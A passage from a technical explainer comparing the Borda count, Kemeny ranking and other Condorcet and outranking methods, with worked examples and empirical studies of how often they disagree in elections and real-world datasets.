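There are n! ways to order n options, which is 6 for three options, 720 for six, more than 3.6 million for ten, and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. Checking them all soon becomes impossible, and there is probably no fast method that always works, because the problem is NP-hard. A fast method for every case would also give fast solutions to a huge class of other problems for which nobody has found one.

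Finding an optimal order can be hard even with only a few criteria. With one or two rankings it is trivial, because copying either ranking gives an optimal order. *Kemeny is NP-hard for 7 Voters* (Peters, 2016) proves that the problem is hard for seven rankings. It was already known to be hard for four, while three and five were still open at the time. The difficulty comes from a long list of options with many overlapping cycles.

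Most real lists are easier to rank than the worst case. Young gives a short proof that Kemeny's method always ranks a Condorcet winner first. If it did not, some other option would be directly above the Condorcet winner, and swapping the two would increase the support without changing any other pair, so the order could not have been the best. The same swap shows that if every option in one group beats every option outside it, the whole group comes first. An analyst can therefore split the list into such groups and solve each separately. If a list has twenty options and no cycle involves more than four of them, this takes no more than a few small searches.

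When a large group remains, an exact algorithm can avoid listing every order. One approach finds the best order for each pair of options, then for each set of three, and so on, by trying each member of a set in last place and using the best order already found for the rest. Twenty options have about a million subsets, which a computer handles easily, but each extra option doubles the number. Young describes another approach, integer programming. For every pair, a variable x(i, j) is 1 if i stands above j and 0 otherwise. The program maximises the sum of each variable times its pairwise weight, subject to x(i, j) + x(j, i) = 1, so that one of the two options stands above the other, and x(i, j) + x(j, k) + x(k, i) ≤ 2, so that no three options form a cycle.

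For very long lists, an approximate order may be enough. The simplest choice is the input ranking with the smallest total distance to the others. Its total is at most twice the Kemeny ranking's, because the distance between two input rankings is at most the sum of their distances to the Kemeny ranking. Another method picks an option at random, puts everything that beats it above and everything else below, and repeats this within each part. In Condorcet's example, picking c first gives the best order, b, c, a. Picking b gives a, b, c, with a support of 100, and picking a gives c, a, b, with a support of 86. Since the result depends on the random picks, it makes sense to run the method many times and keep the order with the most support. Options can also be sorted by Borda points, which came close to the Kemeny ranking on average in simulations by Boehmer and colleagues.

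### Small differences and outranking methods

All these methods treat a one-point lead and a five-point lead the same, but when the scores are rough, a one-point lead may mean nothing. With an indifference threshold, x counts as better than y on a criterion only if x's score exceeds y's by more than a fixed amount, q.

In the running example, A leads B by one point on each of criteria 1, 2 and 3, and B leads A by three points on each of criteria 4 and 5. With q = 1, A's three leads no longer count, and B beats A by 0.4 to 0. A beats C by 0.6 to 0 and B beats C by 0.8 to 0, so the order becomes B, A, C, the same as with a weighted sum. A threshold thus lets a Condorcet method take some account of the size of differences, but the result may depend on q. Here, A wins for any q below 1. An analyst should therefore set the threshold before looking at the result, using what is known about the measurements,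 such as how much a score changes when a second assessor repeats the assessment.

Outranking methods rely heavily on thresholds. The first of them was ELECTRE, which Bernard Roy developed in the 1960s. ELECTRE is built on concordance, the total weight of the criteria on which x is at least as good as y, allowing for the threshold. In the running example with q = 1 and equal weights, the concordance of "B is at least as good as A" is 1, because A is never more than one point ahead. The concordance of "A is at least as good as B" is 0.6. The two can add up to more than 1 because a criterion on which the options differ by no more than the threshold counts for both. In the basic version, x outranks y if the concordance reaches a set level, say 0.7, and x is not so much worse than y on any one criterion that the claim is vetoed. At that level, B outranks A, but A does not outrank B.

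If neither option reaches the required level against the other, ELECTRE leaves them incomparable, so the outcome may be a shortlist or an incomplete order. This is a disadvantage for someone who needs a complete ranking, but it can be more accurate than forcing an order on options that the criteria do not separate.

Outranking is especially useful when the scores aren't comparable. *The EURO 2004 Best Poster Award* (Bisdorff, 2010) describes how five jurors chose the best of 13 posters at an operations research conference. They marked the posters from 0 to 10 on scientific quality (weight 4), contribution to theory or practice (3), originality (2) and presentation (1). One juror used only marks from 4 to 9, another 1 to 10, and a third 5 to 10. Some jurors had also missed some posters. Adding up the marks would have meant assuming that an 8 meant the same from every juror. Instead, Bisdorff,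 who chaired the jury, compared the posters in pairs and counted a missing mark for neither poster.

In three jurors' marks, for example, poster 10 was at least as good as poster 4 on everything except one juror's mark for scientific quality, so it had 26 of the 30 points of weight. Poster 4 was at least as good as poster 10 on only two marks, both for scientific quality, which gave it 8 points. Poster 10 was a Condorcet winner among all the posters, and the jury chose it unanimously.

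PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, also compares options in pairs, but the strength of a preference grows with the difference in scores. In a simple version, a lead of four points or more counts in full and smaller leads count in proportion, so a one-point lead counts as a quarter. In the running example with equal weights, A's preference over B is 3 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.15, and B's over A is 2 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.30. An option's net flow is the sum of its preferences over its rivals minus the sum of their preferences over it. The net flows are 0.75 for B, 0.25 for A and −1.00 for C.

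Ranking by net flow makes PROMETHEE closer to a weighted sum than its pairwise comparisons suggest. If every lead counts in full, however small, the net flows are 0.8 for B, 0.4 for A and −1.2 for C, and B still comes first, although A beats B 0.6 to 0.4. With this setting, the net flow always gives the same order as the Borda count. In Bisdorff's example with 25 rankings, it puts b ahead of c, even though c is the Condorcet winner.

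## Why can the two choose different winners from the same rankings?

The pairwise tally is enough to work out both the Borda count and the Condorcet winner. The two can disagree because the Borda count adds up the margins of an option's wins and losses, whereas a Condorcet winner only has to beat every other option, however narrowly.

### Borda points from the pairwise tally

If there are m options, the one in position r on a criterion gets m − r points, one for each option ranked below it.

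Now let T(a, x) be the entry in the pairwise tally for a against x. Each criterion that ranks a above x adds its weight once to T(a, x) and, because of the point that a gets for beating x, once to a's Borda total. Adding up over all the rivals gives

Borda total of a = T(a, x) + T(a, y) + T(a, z) + …

which is the sum of a's row in the tally. Ties cause no trouble if each tied option gets half a point in the count and half the weight in the tally. Saari (1999), in *Explaining All Three-Alternative Voting Outcomes*, thinks that Borda probably knew of this relationship.

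The weights sum to 1, so T(a, x) is 1/2 plus half of a's margin over x. Sorting the options by Borda total therefore gives the same order as sorting them by the sum of their margins. The margins in the running example with equal weights are as follows.

| | against A | against B | against C | Sum of margins | Contests won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| B | −0.2 | – | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
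| C | −0.2 | −1.0 | – | −1.2 | 0 |

A wins both of its contests by a little. B loses one by a little and wins the other by as much as possible, which puts it first on the Borda count. If we kept only the sign of each margin, the sums would be 2, 0 and −2, and A would be first.

The gap between two options' Borda totals splits into two parts:

Borda total of a − Borda total of b = [T(a, b) − T(b, a)] + the sum of [T(a, x) − T(b, x)] over every other option x

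A majority comparison of a and b uses only the head-to-head margin, T(a, b) − T(b, a). The Borda count also includes how much better or worse a does than b against the other options. A beats B by 0.2 head to head, but A scores only 0.6 against C while B scores 1.0. A's Borda score minus B's is therefore 0.2 + (0.6 − 1.0) = −0.2, which ranks B above A. With only two options, there are no other results to include, so the methods always agree.

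Condorcet objected to this, complaining that votes about Jack settled the order of Peter and Paul. The usual defence is that C's position contains information about A and B. On criteria 1 to 3, A is one place above B. On criteria 4 and 5, C comes between them, so B is two places above A. B's two leads of two places outweigh A's three leads of one place. The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Risse quotes in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, described the Borda count as a rough way of judging how strongly a voter prefers one option to another from the number of options in between. Maskin, in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it rules out any use of strength of preference. Maskin's weaker condition lets the overall order of two options also depend on how many options each ranking puts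 between them. Only the Borda count meets both this condition and several others that nearly all methods in use satisfy.

We can check this estimate of strength against the measured scores in the running example. Each of B's two-place leads is worth three points and each of A's one-place leads is worth one, so here the larger leads in places are also the larger leads in points. But suppose B, C and A had scored 5.2, 5.1 and 5.0 on criteria 4 and 5. The rankings would be the same and the Borda count would still choose B, although the scores would now sum to 34 for A and 31.4 for B. Places are good evidence of distance only when the options are spread fairly evenly along each criterion.

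### The weights at which the winner changes

Criteria 1 to 3 all rank the projects A, B, C, and criteria 4 and 5 both rank them B, C, A. The result therefore depends only on W, the total weight of criteria 1 to 3.

A has weight W against 1 − W in its comparisons with both B and C, so it is the Condorcet winner when W is above 1/2. Adding up the rows of the tally gives Borda totals of 2W for A, 2 − W for B and 1 − W for C. A's total is higher than B's only when 2W > 2 − W, or W > 2/3, so B wins the Borda count when W is between 1/2 and 2/3. A needs more than twice B's weight because it is only one place above B in the rankings that favor it, and two places below B in the others.

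| W | Condorcet winner | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | B | B |
| between 1/2 and 2/3 | A | B |
| above 2/3 | A | A |

Equal weights give W = 0.6, which is inside the band where the methods disagree. The differential weights used earlier, 0.4 for the first criterion and 0.15 for each of the others, give W = 0.7. With these weights, A wins the Borda count by 1.4 to 1.3, agreeing with the majority, but the weighted sum of the measured scores still favours B.

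The upper limit depends on the scoring rule. If second place is worth s, A's total is W and B's is (1 − W) + sW, so A wins when W is above 1/(2 − s). That gives 1/2 for plurality voting, 2/3 for the Borda count and nearly the same, 0.663, for reciprocal rank fusion with k = 60. As s approaches 1, the limit approaches 1, and A can win only if criteria 4 and 5 have almost no weight. Adding options that rank between B and A on those two criteria would also raise the limit, because it would increase B's lead. Plurality voting agrees with the majority at every W in this profile, but the next examples show that this is a coincidence.

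### When no scoring rule chooses the Condorcet winner

In the running example, at least one scoring rule selects A. Condorcet's example with 81 voters, where a, b and c stand for Peter, Paul and Jack, is more troublesome.

| Number of rankings | Order |
|---|---|
| 30 | a, b, c |
| 1 | a, c, b |
| 29 | b, a, c |
| 10 | b, c, a |
| 10 | c, a, b |
| 1 | c, b, a |

Option a beats b by 41 votes to 40 and c by 60 to 21, while b beats c by 69 to 12. On the Borda count, b's nine extra votes against c outweigh its one-vote loss to a, so b leads by 109 to 101.

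Changing the points cannot make a win unless second place is worth more than first. In these rankings, a has 31 first places and 39 second places, b has 39 first places and 31 second places, and both are last 11 times. If first place is worth 1, second place s, and last place 0, then a gets 31 + 39s and b gets 39 + 31s, so b leads by 8(1 − s). The two tie when s = 1, and b wins whenever s is less than 1.

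Saari has a tidier example with 18 rankings: three abc, five acb, one bca, six bac and three cba. Each option comes second six times, so the points for second place don't affect who wins. Option a has eight first places, b has seven and c has three, so a wins by one point under every scoring rule. But b beats both a and c head to head, by 10 to 8.

With three options, an option with both the most first places and the fewest last places wins under every scoring rule. *On the likelihood of Condorcet's profiles* (Merlin, Tataru and Valognes, 2000) uses this to calculate how often all scoring rules agree on an option other than the Condorcet winner. The result is only 1.8% for large electorates in which all six rankings are equally likely.

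The conflict can be worse when there are more options. In *Paradoxes of voting*, Fishburn (1974) studied sets of rankings in which another option gets more points than the Condorcet winner under any scoring rule that gives each place more points than the next. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, the general theorem is that for any number of options m, where m is three or more, some set of rankings has a Condorcet winner that at least m − 2 other options outscore under every scoring rule. With ten options, eight can finish above the Condorcet winner. Fishburn concluded from simulations on random rankings that such extreme cases are very unlikely in practice.

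One example in the same paper has 101 voters and nine options. Option x beats each of the others by 51 to 50. Of the 51 voters who prefer x to y, 30 put x second and y third, and 21 put x fourth and y fifth. The other 50 voters all put y first, with x sixth on 31 ballots and last on 19. On the Borda count, y has 664 points and x has 408.

This example is close to the strongest case for the Borda count, since it is hard to believe that x is the better choice. The case is weaker if the seven other options are only filler. If four of them were minor variations on one proposal, for instance, a gap of five places might represent a small difference. A Condorcet method avoids this uncertainty by ignoring the gaps, but here it must let one voter out of 101 outweigh everything else in the rankings.

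### How far apart the results can be

A Condorcet loser is an option that loses to every other by a weighted majority. The Borda count never puts one first, because it gets less than half the weight in each of its contests and so has a below-average Borda total. A Condorcet winner's total is always above average, so it never comes last and always finishes ahead of the Condorcet loser, if there is one.

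With three options, the Borda and Condorcet methods have little room to disagree. If the majorities form a full order without ties, the Borda winner must be first or second in that order. With more options, they can disagree more. In Fishburn's theorem, the Condorcet winner may be second from the bottom on the Borda count, but its total is still above average because the option below it lowers the average.

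Other scoring rules don't offer this protection. Borda argued against plurality voting with an example in which eight voters rank the options a, b, c, seven rank them b, c, a and six rank them c, b, a. Plurality voting elects a with eight first places, although the other 13 voters put it last and it loses to both b and c by 13 to 8. Borda's method elects b with 28 points, against 19 for c and 16 for a.

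Fishburn and Gehrlein (1976), in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle*, showed that every scoring rule except the Borda count can pick the Condorcet loser, the option that loses to every other option head to head. For example, suppose first place is worth 1 point, second place 0.6 and last place 0, and there are six rankings y, x, z, six rankings z, x, y and one y, z, x. Option x is the Condorcet loser because it loses to both y and z by 7 to 6. But x wins on points, with 7.2 from its twelve second places, while y scores 7 and z scores 6.6. The same can happen with any second-place value above 0.5, given enough rankings with x in the middle. With a value below 0.5, a Condorcet loser can win by having many first places and slightly more last places.

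A rule close to the Borda count rarely chooses a Condorcet loser. On average it is safer than a rule further away, but not in every case. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, proved that for any scoring rule except the Borda count, and any other scoring rule compared with it, there is some profile where the first elects the Condorcet loser and the second does not. The 13 rankings above are an example, since plurality voting elects y. Reciprocal rank fusion can therefore put first an option that loses every contest, even though it is close to the Borda count on three options.

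### Do some rankings cancel out?

Most of the literature treats Condorcet's example with 81 voters as a problem for the Borda count, but Saari thinks it shows a fault in majority voting.

The argument starts with ten of the voters who rank the options a, b, c, the ten who rank them b, c, a and the ten who rank them c, a, b. Among these 30 voters, each option comes first, second and last ten times, so Saari says that their votes should cancel out, just as opposing votes do when there are two candidates. The remaining 51 voters prefer b to a by 30 to 21 and b to c by 49 to 2, which makes b the Condorcet winner. Removing the 30 votes takes 30 Borda points from each option, so b still leads a by 8.

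The change occurs because the 30 voters are not tied in the pairwise tally. They prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, each by 20 to 10, and this cycle helps a against b. Saari proved that for three options a cyclic part like this explains every difference between the Borda order and the majorities. To remove it, we add the margins of a over b, b over c and c over a, then subtract a third of the total from each. The margins are 1, 57 and −39, so the total is 19 and we subtract 6⅓ from each. Now b leads a by 5⅓, a leads c by 45⅓ and b leads c by 50⅔, which is the sum of the other two. The majorities now give the same order as the Borda count.

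The same thing happens in the running example. If we add two rankings each of A, C, B; C, B, A; and B, A, C, the six new rankings are balanced between the projects. A beat B by 3 to 2 before, but now B beats A by 6 to 5 and C by 7 to 4. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proved that, under any Condorcet method, adding a balanced cycle must sometimes change the winner.

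A related proof by William Zwicker has a practical consequence for organisations that use a Condorcet method. An option can tie for first in one panel and win in another, yet lose when the panels vote together. Suppose that one panel of six referees has two each of abc, bca and cab, and that a second panel has one abc and two bac. All three options tie in the first panel, and b wins in the second. If we pool the nine rankings, a beats both b and c by 5 to 4. Such a reversal cannot happen under a scoring rule, because an option's pooled total is the sum of its totals from the two panels.

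Whether the 30 votes cancel depends on what we are counting. Risse, who defends the Kemeny ranking, points out that removing them isn't neutral if we are counting opinions about pairs, because the view that a is better than b loses 20 supporters while the opposite view loses only 10. Two opposite rankings, such as a, b, c and c, b, a, do cancel, because every opinion about a pair in one is matched by its opposite in the other. Removing both changes neither the Borda ranking nor the Kemeny ranking. Insisting that cycles must cancel too already assumes that the purpose is to compare the options' places in the lists. Risse concludes that neither side can refute the other and that both methods are reasonable.

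| | Do abc and cba cancel? | Do abc, bca and cab cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet methods based on margins | yes | no |
| Borda count | yes | yes |
| Other scoring rules | no | yes |

In the table's cycle, a is above b by the gap between first and second place on one list, and by the gap between second and third on another. On the remaining list, b is above a by the gap between first and third. These leads cancel if preferences have sizes that add up along a list, as every scoring rule assumes. If a ranking only records which of two options is better, then two lists favor a and one favors b, and there is no reason to call it a tie. Saari's argument is therefore a good explanation of where the methods differ, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that places in a ranking measure the size of a preference.

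Saari also argues that majority voting ignores the fact that voters have transitive preferences. The rankings abc, bca and cab produce the same pairwise tally as three irrational voters, two who prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, and one who has the opposite preferences. Majority voting therefore gives a cycle for both groups, which in Saari's view is the right answer for the irrational voters but not for the others. Risse replies that both sides in the dispute assume that voters have submitted rankings, so we know that none of them are irrational. A simpler reply is that each Borda total is the sum of a row of the tally, so the Borda count also gives both groups the same result, a tie. If a cycle is the right answer for the irrational voters, the Borda count gets that case wrong.

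Saari's complaint about sudden changes is stronger. Suppose that, with 17,000 voters, the orders a, c, b and b, a, c tie for best by Kemeny's method. One more voter can then decide whether b comes first or last. Risse answers that a single vote can always tip a majority decision, which is true, but falling from first place to last is a bigger change than losing a close contest. The two orders tie only if b's win over one rival is exactly as large as its loss to the other. Its margins then add up to zero, so the Borda count puts b in the middle, and one more voter will not move it far unless all three options are nearly level. This is an advantage of the Borda count for anyone who needs a full ranking that stays stable when the data change slightly.

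Young's statistical defence of the Kemeny ranking leads to a different reply about cancelling. Suppose there is a correct order and voters judge each pair correctly with a probability greater than 1/2. Then the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes is the most likely to be correct. The 30 voters in the cycle cast 50 pairwise votes that agree with a, b, c and only 40 that agree with b, a, c. Removing these voters therefore discards evidence for the first order over the second, even though they do not favour any option for first place. Over all 81 voters, a, b, c has 170 pairwise votes and b, a, c has 169.

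But Young's model does not always favour a if the question is which single option is best. When p is only just above 1/2, the Borda winner is the most likely to be best. In Condorcet's example, we can find the threshold by comparing the total probability of the two orders that put a first with that of the two that put b first. If all six orders are equally likely to begin with, b is more likely than a to be best when p is below about 0.515, and a is more likely when p is higher.

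## How often do they disagree on real data?

Theorists built most of the examples above to make the methods disagree, so they don't show how common disagreement is. The usual measure is Condorcet efficiency, which is how often a method picks the Condorcet winner when one exists. It leaves out profiles without a Condorcet winner, so we also need to know how common those are.

### Random rankings

Many theoretical figures are based on impartial culture, the assumption that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. For three options and a very large electorate, Merlin and colleagues report that a Condorcet winner exists 91.2% of the time and that the Borda count misses it in almost 10% of cases. Plurality voting misses it in about 24% of the cases where it exists. Under this assumption, no scoring rule does better than the Borda count, whatever the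 number of options. Impartial culture is also the basis for the earlier figure of 1.8% for profiles in which all scoring rules agree on an option other than the Condorcet winner.

Random rankings are a hard case because no option has a real lead. If a million voters choose at random, the typical margin between two options is about 1,000 votes, or 0.1%. Merlin and colleagues call the assumption of random rankings "a rather extreme case" and treat the resulting figures as low estimates of Condorcet efficiency. They cite a model by Tanguian in which voters' preferences have strengths as well as an order. In that model, the Borda count and the majority principle almost always agree once the electorate is large enough.

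A common alternative assumption is that every way of dividing the electorate among the six possible rankings of three options is equally likely, which makes lopsided electorates much more common. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) shows that a Condorcet winner then exists in 15 out of 16 cases, and that the best scoring rule, which is only slightly better than the Borda count, picks it 92.5% of the time. For three options and many voters, the two assumptions give similar answers.

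*On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) shows that some distributions of rankings produce cycles more often than random rankings do, although researchers sometimes describe random rankings as the worst case, as *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) does. Suppose that voters hold only the rankings abc, bca and cab, each with probability 1/3. About a third of a large electorate will hold each one, and the majorities will almost always form a cycle.

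The same paper also covers few voters and many options, the usual case in decisions with several criteria. With three random rankings, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of options, so four times as many options halve it. With five rankings, eight times as many options cut it to a quarter.

### Races, charts and indicators

Boehmer and Schaar (2023), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, gathered 7,582 sets of rankings, mostly from sources other than elections. In their Formula 1 data, for example, each vote ranks the drivers by their times on one lap. In their city data, each vote ranks 216 cities by one of twelve quality-of-life indicators. They deleted options and votes until every remaining vote ranked every remaining option. Then they drew 500 samples of 15 options and 30 votes from each of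 twelve datasets. The same vote could be drawn more than once, so drawing 30 votes from the twelve city indicators is much like giving the indicators random weights.

Overall, 86% of the samples had a Condorcet winner. The figure was around 96% for rankings that change little from one to the next, such as weekly boxing and tennis rankings, but only 37% for the cities.

Ties explain part of the gap. With 30 votes, a contest can end 15 to 15. A further 28% of the city samples had an option that lost no contest but tied at least one. Theorists often rule out ties by assuming an odd number of voters, as *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (2020) does, and a 31st vote would have given some of these samples a Condorcet winner. In the remaining 35%, every option lost to some other option, which requires a cycle. All 500 city samples come from a single table on one website,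 so the 37% describes those twelve indicators and may not hold for city rankings in general.

When a Condorcet winner existed, the Borda count picked it 88% of the time across all the datasets. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, also picked it 88% of the time, and instant-runoff voting picked it 94% of the time. But on the city data, plurality fell to 46% and instant-runoff to 60%. The Borda count never fell below 77%, and its lowest rates were on the Formula 1 data, where the other rules did much better.

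A likely reason for the Formula 1 result is that a driver can lose many places on one bad lap. Suppose that one of 15 drivers is fastest on 27 laps out of 30 and slowest on the other three because of pit stops. This driver gets 27 × 14 = 378 Borda points. A rival who is second on the 27 laps and fastest on the other three gets 27 × 13 + 3 × 14 = 393 and wins, despite losing to the first driver on 27 laps. Penalizing very slow laps makes sense if the aim is to find the shortest total time, but not if the aim is to find the fastest car on a clear track.

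Boehmer and Schaar also measured how often two rules chose the same winner, with ties broken by a fixed order of the options. Agreement ranged from 74% for the Borda count and plurality to 96% for instant-runoff and plurality with a runoff. In samples without a Condorcet winner, instant-runoff and plurality with a runoff still agreed 82% of the time, but agreement between every other pair fell by 27 to 48 percentage points. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which both use the full rankings, still agreed fairly often. Much of the high agreement in the full data therefore arises because most samples have a Condorcet winner and most rules tend to choose it.

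The rules' full rankings differed more than their winners did. Boehmer and Schaar compared the rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. On average over all the samples, only the Borda count, Copeland's method and the Kemeny ranking had correlations above 0.5 with one another. For the boxing data, the correlation between Copeland and Kemeny was 0.98, but for the city data most pairs of rules gave unrelated rankings.

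There are two likely reasons for this. In every dataset except the cities, the votes agreed more about which options belong near the top or bottom than about which belong in the middle, so rules can share a winner and still order the middle differently. Plurality also has trouble separating 15 options with only 30 first-place votes, so its low correlations with other rules are partly a result of the sample size. Earlier studies, which mostly used three to five options and many more voters, found much higher correlations.

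### Political elections

National elections produce far fewer cycles than the city indicators. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) studied 253 elections in 59 countries, using surveys in which people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings as ties and unrated parties last. The average election had about 1,730 respondents. A cycle prevented a Condorcet winner in only one election, the 2011 presidential election in Peru, and that cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for under-represented groups of voters. Of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates, five formed a cycle.

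These results could have depended on which respondents happened to be surveyed, so Barbaro and Kurella drew 10,000 new samples from the respondents in each election. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the samples had a cycle. The results were less clear-cut in a study of 196 parliamentary elections by Desai and Kalandrakis, which Barbaro and Kurella mention. Every election had a party that no other party beat, but few had one that beat all the others.

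The figures are similar for real ranked-choice elections. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections in its data. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) and *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* (2026) each found one in more than 99% of simulated elections, and the second paper also found one in more than 99% of its real elections.

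The Borda count usually picks the Condorcet winner, as it did in 93.4% of Barbaro and Kurella's elections. In *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, Fox and Bruyns (2025) recalculated 421 US ranked-choice elections, 419 of which had a Condorcet winner. Many voters had ranked only some of the candidates, so the Borda result depended on how the count treated incomplete ballots.

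| Treatment of short ballots | Condorcet winner missed |
|---|---|
| Unranked candidates share the leftover points equally | 3.1% |
| Unranked candidates get nothing | 4.8% |
| Unranked candidates get nothing, and ranked candidates get fewer points | 5.5% |

Under the last rule, a voter who ranks only one candidate gives that candidate one point, however many candidates there were. The differences between these treatments are nearly as large as the 3.1%, so an organisation that accepts incomplete rankings should decide how to count them before it sees the results.

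Fox and Bruyns also tried points that double with each place, and these missed the Condorcet winner in 2.6% of the elections. The Borda count is the best scoring rule by this measure for random rankings, but on these ballots it did worse than the doubling points, though only by about two elections.

Some of the elections in which the Borda count missed the Condorcet winner were close. In the 2021 Democratic primary for Queens borough president, Richards beat Crowley by 92,222 votes to 91,153, and both beat Van Bramer. But Crowley won under every version of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tried. Among voters who ranked all three, Crowley had more two-place leads over Richards. On these ballots, 15,573 voters ranked Crowley first, Van Bramer second and Richards third, while 13,493 ranked them in the reverse order.

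The result of a 2022 race for the Alaska House is harder to explain as a near tie. The Republican, Sarah Vance, had 52% of the first places and so was the Condorcet winner. Two independents, Louis Flora and Ginger Bryant, split the rest, and more than 90% of their supporters ranked Vance last or not at all. Under a version of the Borda count that shares a ballot's leftover points equally among the candidates it leaves unranked, Flora beat Vance by 92.5 points. If Bryant had not run, Vance would have won. This was the only election Fox and Bruyns found in which this version of the Borda count defeated a candidate with a majority of first places.

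*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* reports that the Borda count often picks winners closer to the median voter than Condorcet methods do. When the methods pick different winners, the Borda winner may be the more moderate one, which some people would count in Borda's favour.

### Elections with a cycle

The two American elections without a Condorcet winner both had a three-way cycle. In the 2022 race for an Oakland school board seat, by Todd and Volić's count, Hutchinson beat Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 557 and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all set aside Hutchinson's loss to Manigo, the smallest of the three margins, and elect Hutchinson, who also won the actual instant-runoff count. The Borda count adds up each candidate's margins, which gives Resnick 557 − 299 = 258 and Hutchinson 299 − 46 = 253, so Resnick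 wins.

In the other election, for a Minneapolis council seat in 2021, Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73 and Worlobah beat Arab by 15. The three Condorcet methods choose Worlobah, and every version of the Borda count that Fox and Bruyns tried chooses Arab.

Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze also agreed in 12 of the 14 Scottish elections without a Condorcet winner, and minimax found a tie in the other two. The three methods did not clearly choose different winners in any of these 16 elections. For someone choosing a winner from ballots like these, whether to use a Condorcet method or the Borda count matters much more than which of these three Condorcet methods to use.

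### Why the figures differ

Online polls fall between national elections and city indicators (see table). Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in 73.6% of 22,309 polls from the Condorcet Internet Voting Service, a free website where anyone can set up a ranked poll.

| Data | Options | Rankings | Condorcet winner exists | Borda count picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 3 | very many | 91.2% | about 90% |
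| National surveys, Barbaro and Kurella | up to 9 | 1,730 | 99.6% | 93.4% |
| American ranked-choice elections | 5 | 70,794 | 99.6% | 94.5% to 96.9% |
| Scottish council elections | 7 | 5,125 | 98.7% | – |
| CIVS polls | 9 | 33 | 73.6% | – |
| Boehmer and Schaar, all datasets | 15 | 30 | 86% | 88% |
| Boehmer and Schaar, cities | 15 | 30 | 37% | 77% or more |

The numbers of options and rankings for the surveys, elections and polls are averages. The CIVS averages cover only the polls with a Condorcet winner. The last column for American elections comes from Fox and Bruyns's slightly smaller set.

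The number of voters explains part of the pattern. If 52% of a large population prefer a to b, a random sample of 33 people will put b ahead about 41% of the time, while a sample of 5,125 will do so about once in 500 times. Small polls therefore reverse many narrow majorities by chance, and some of these reversals create cycles. Small polls also produce more exact ties, so some of the 26.4% of CIVS polls without a Condorcet winner may not contain a cycle.

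In elections, voters also tend to see the options in a similar way. If all voters placed the parties on one line from left to right and preferred nearer parties to more distant ones, the middle voter's favourite party would beat every other party head-to-head. Real voters don't fit this pattern exactly, but Barbaro and Kurella found that left-right distance alone accounts for about half of the variation in how people rate parties.

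In the 2017 Dutch election, voters' left-right preferences helped prevent a cycle even though the contests were close. Among 938 respondents, the centre-left D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and VVD beat the green party GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Both results would have to flip to create a cycle in which GroenLinks beats VVD, VVD beats D66 and D66 beats GroenLinks. Voters who rank GroenLinks first, VVD second and D66 last would help flip both, but only 50 respondents chose that ranking, because few people who like a party on the left prefer one on the right to one in the middle. It would take 16 more voters with that ranking to flip both results.

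Boehmer and Schaar's samples all have 30 votes and 15 options, so the effect of similarity between rankings can be separated from the effect of the number of votes and options. The American football samples come from about 13 weekly rankings per season, nearly the same number as the twelve indicators used for the cities. About 96% of the football samples had a Condorcet winner, compared with 37% of the city samples. The weekly rankings agree because each one starts from much the same information as the one before.

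Fifteen options form 105 pairs, and two random rankings would disagree on the order of 52.5 of them on average. The average disagreement was about 4 pairs between two votes in a boxing sample, 33 between two laps in a Formula 1 sample and 49 between two votes in a city sample. About one pair of votes in twelve in a city sample is the same indicator drawn twice, with no disagreement, so two different indicators must disagree on nearly 54 pairs on average, slightly more than chance. The city indicators measure different things, and some conflict. Boehmer and Schaar give the example of large cities, which tend to have more health care and also more pollution.

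Safer and more comfortable cars usually cost more, so a buyer's rankings of cars by price, safety and comfort are likely to resemble the city data more than the election data. The 99% figure for elections is therefore a poor guide to how often such a buyer will find a Condorcet winner.

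## What happens when an option or a criterion is added or removed?

The options and criteria in a decision often change. A firm hears of another site, an applicant withdraws, or a statistical office adds an indicator to its index. Some methods can then reverse the order of two options whose own results have not changed.

### Arrow's condition

Under Arrow's independence condition, the overall order of options a and b must depend only on how each criterion orders those two. Strictly speaking, the condition compares sets of rankings of the same options, so it does not cover adding or removing one. Maskin extends it to those cases by treating a candidate who does not run as one whom every voter ranks last. Under the Borda count, removing an option and ranking it last on every criterion leave the other options in the same order, because a last-place option gives each of its rivals the same number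 of extra points.

People usually want independence in order to prevent spoilers. In one of Maskin's examples, 40% of voters rank Trump, Kasich, Rubio; 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Plurality voting elects Trump with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the last group moved Rubio to the bottom, Kasich would win with 60%, even though no voter would have changed the order in which they rank Kasich and Trump.

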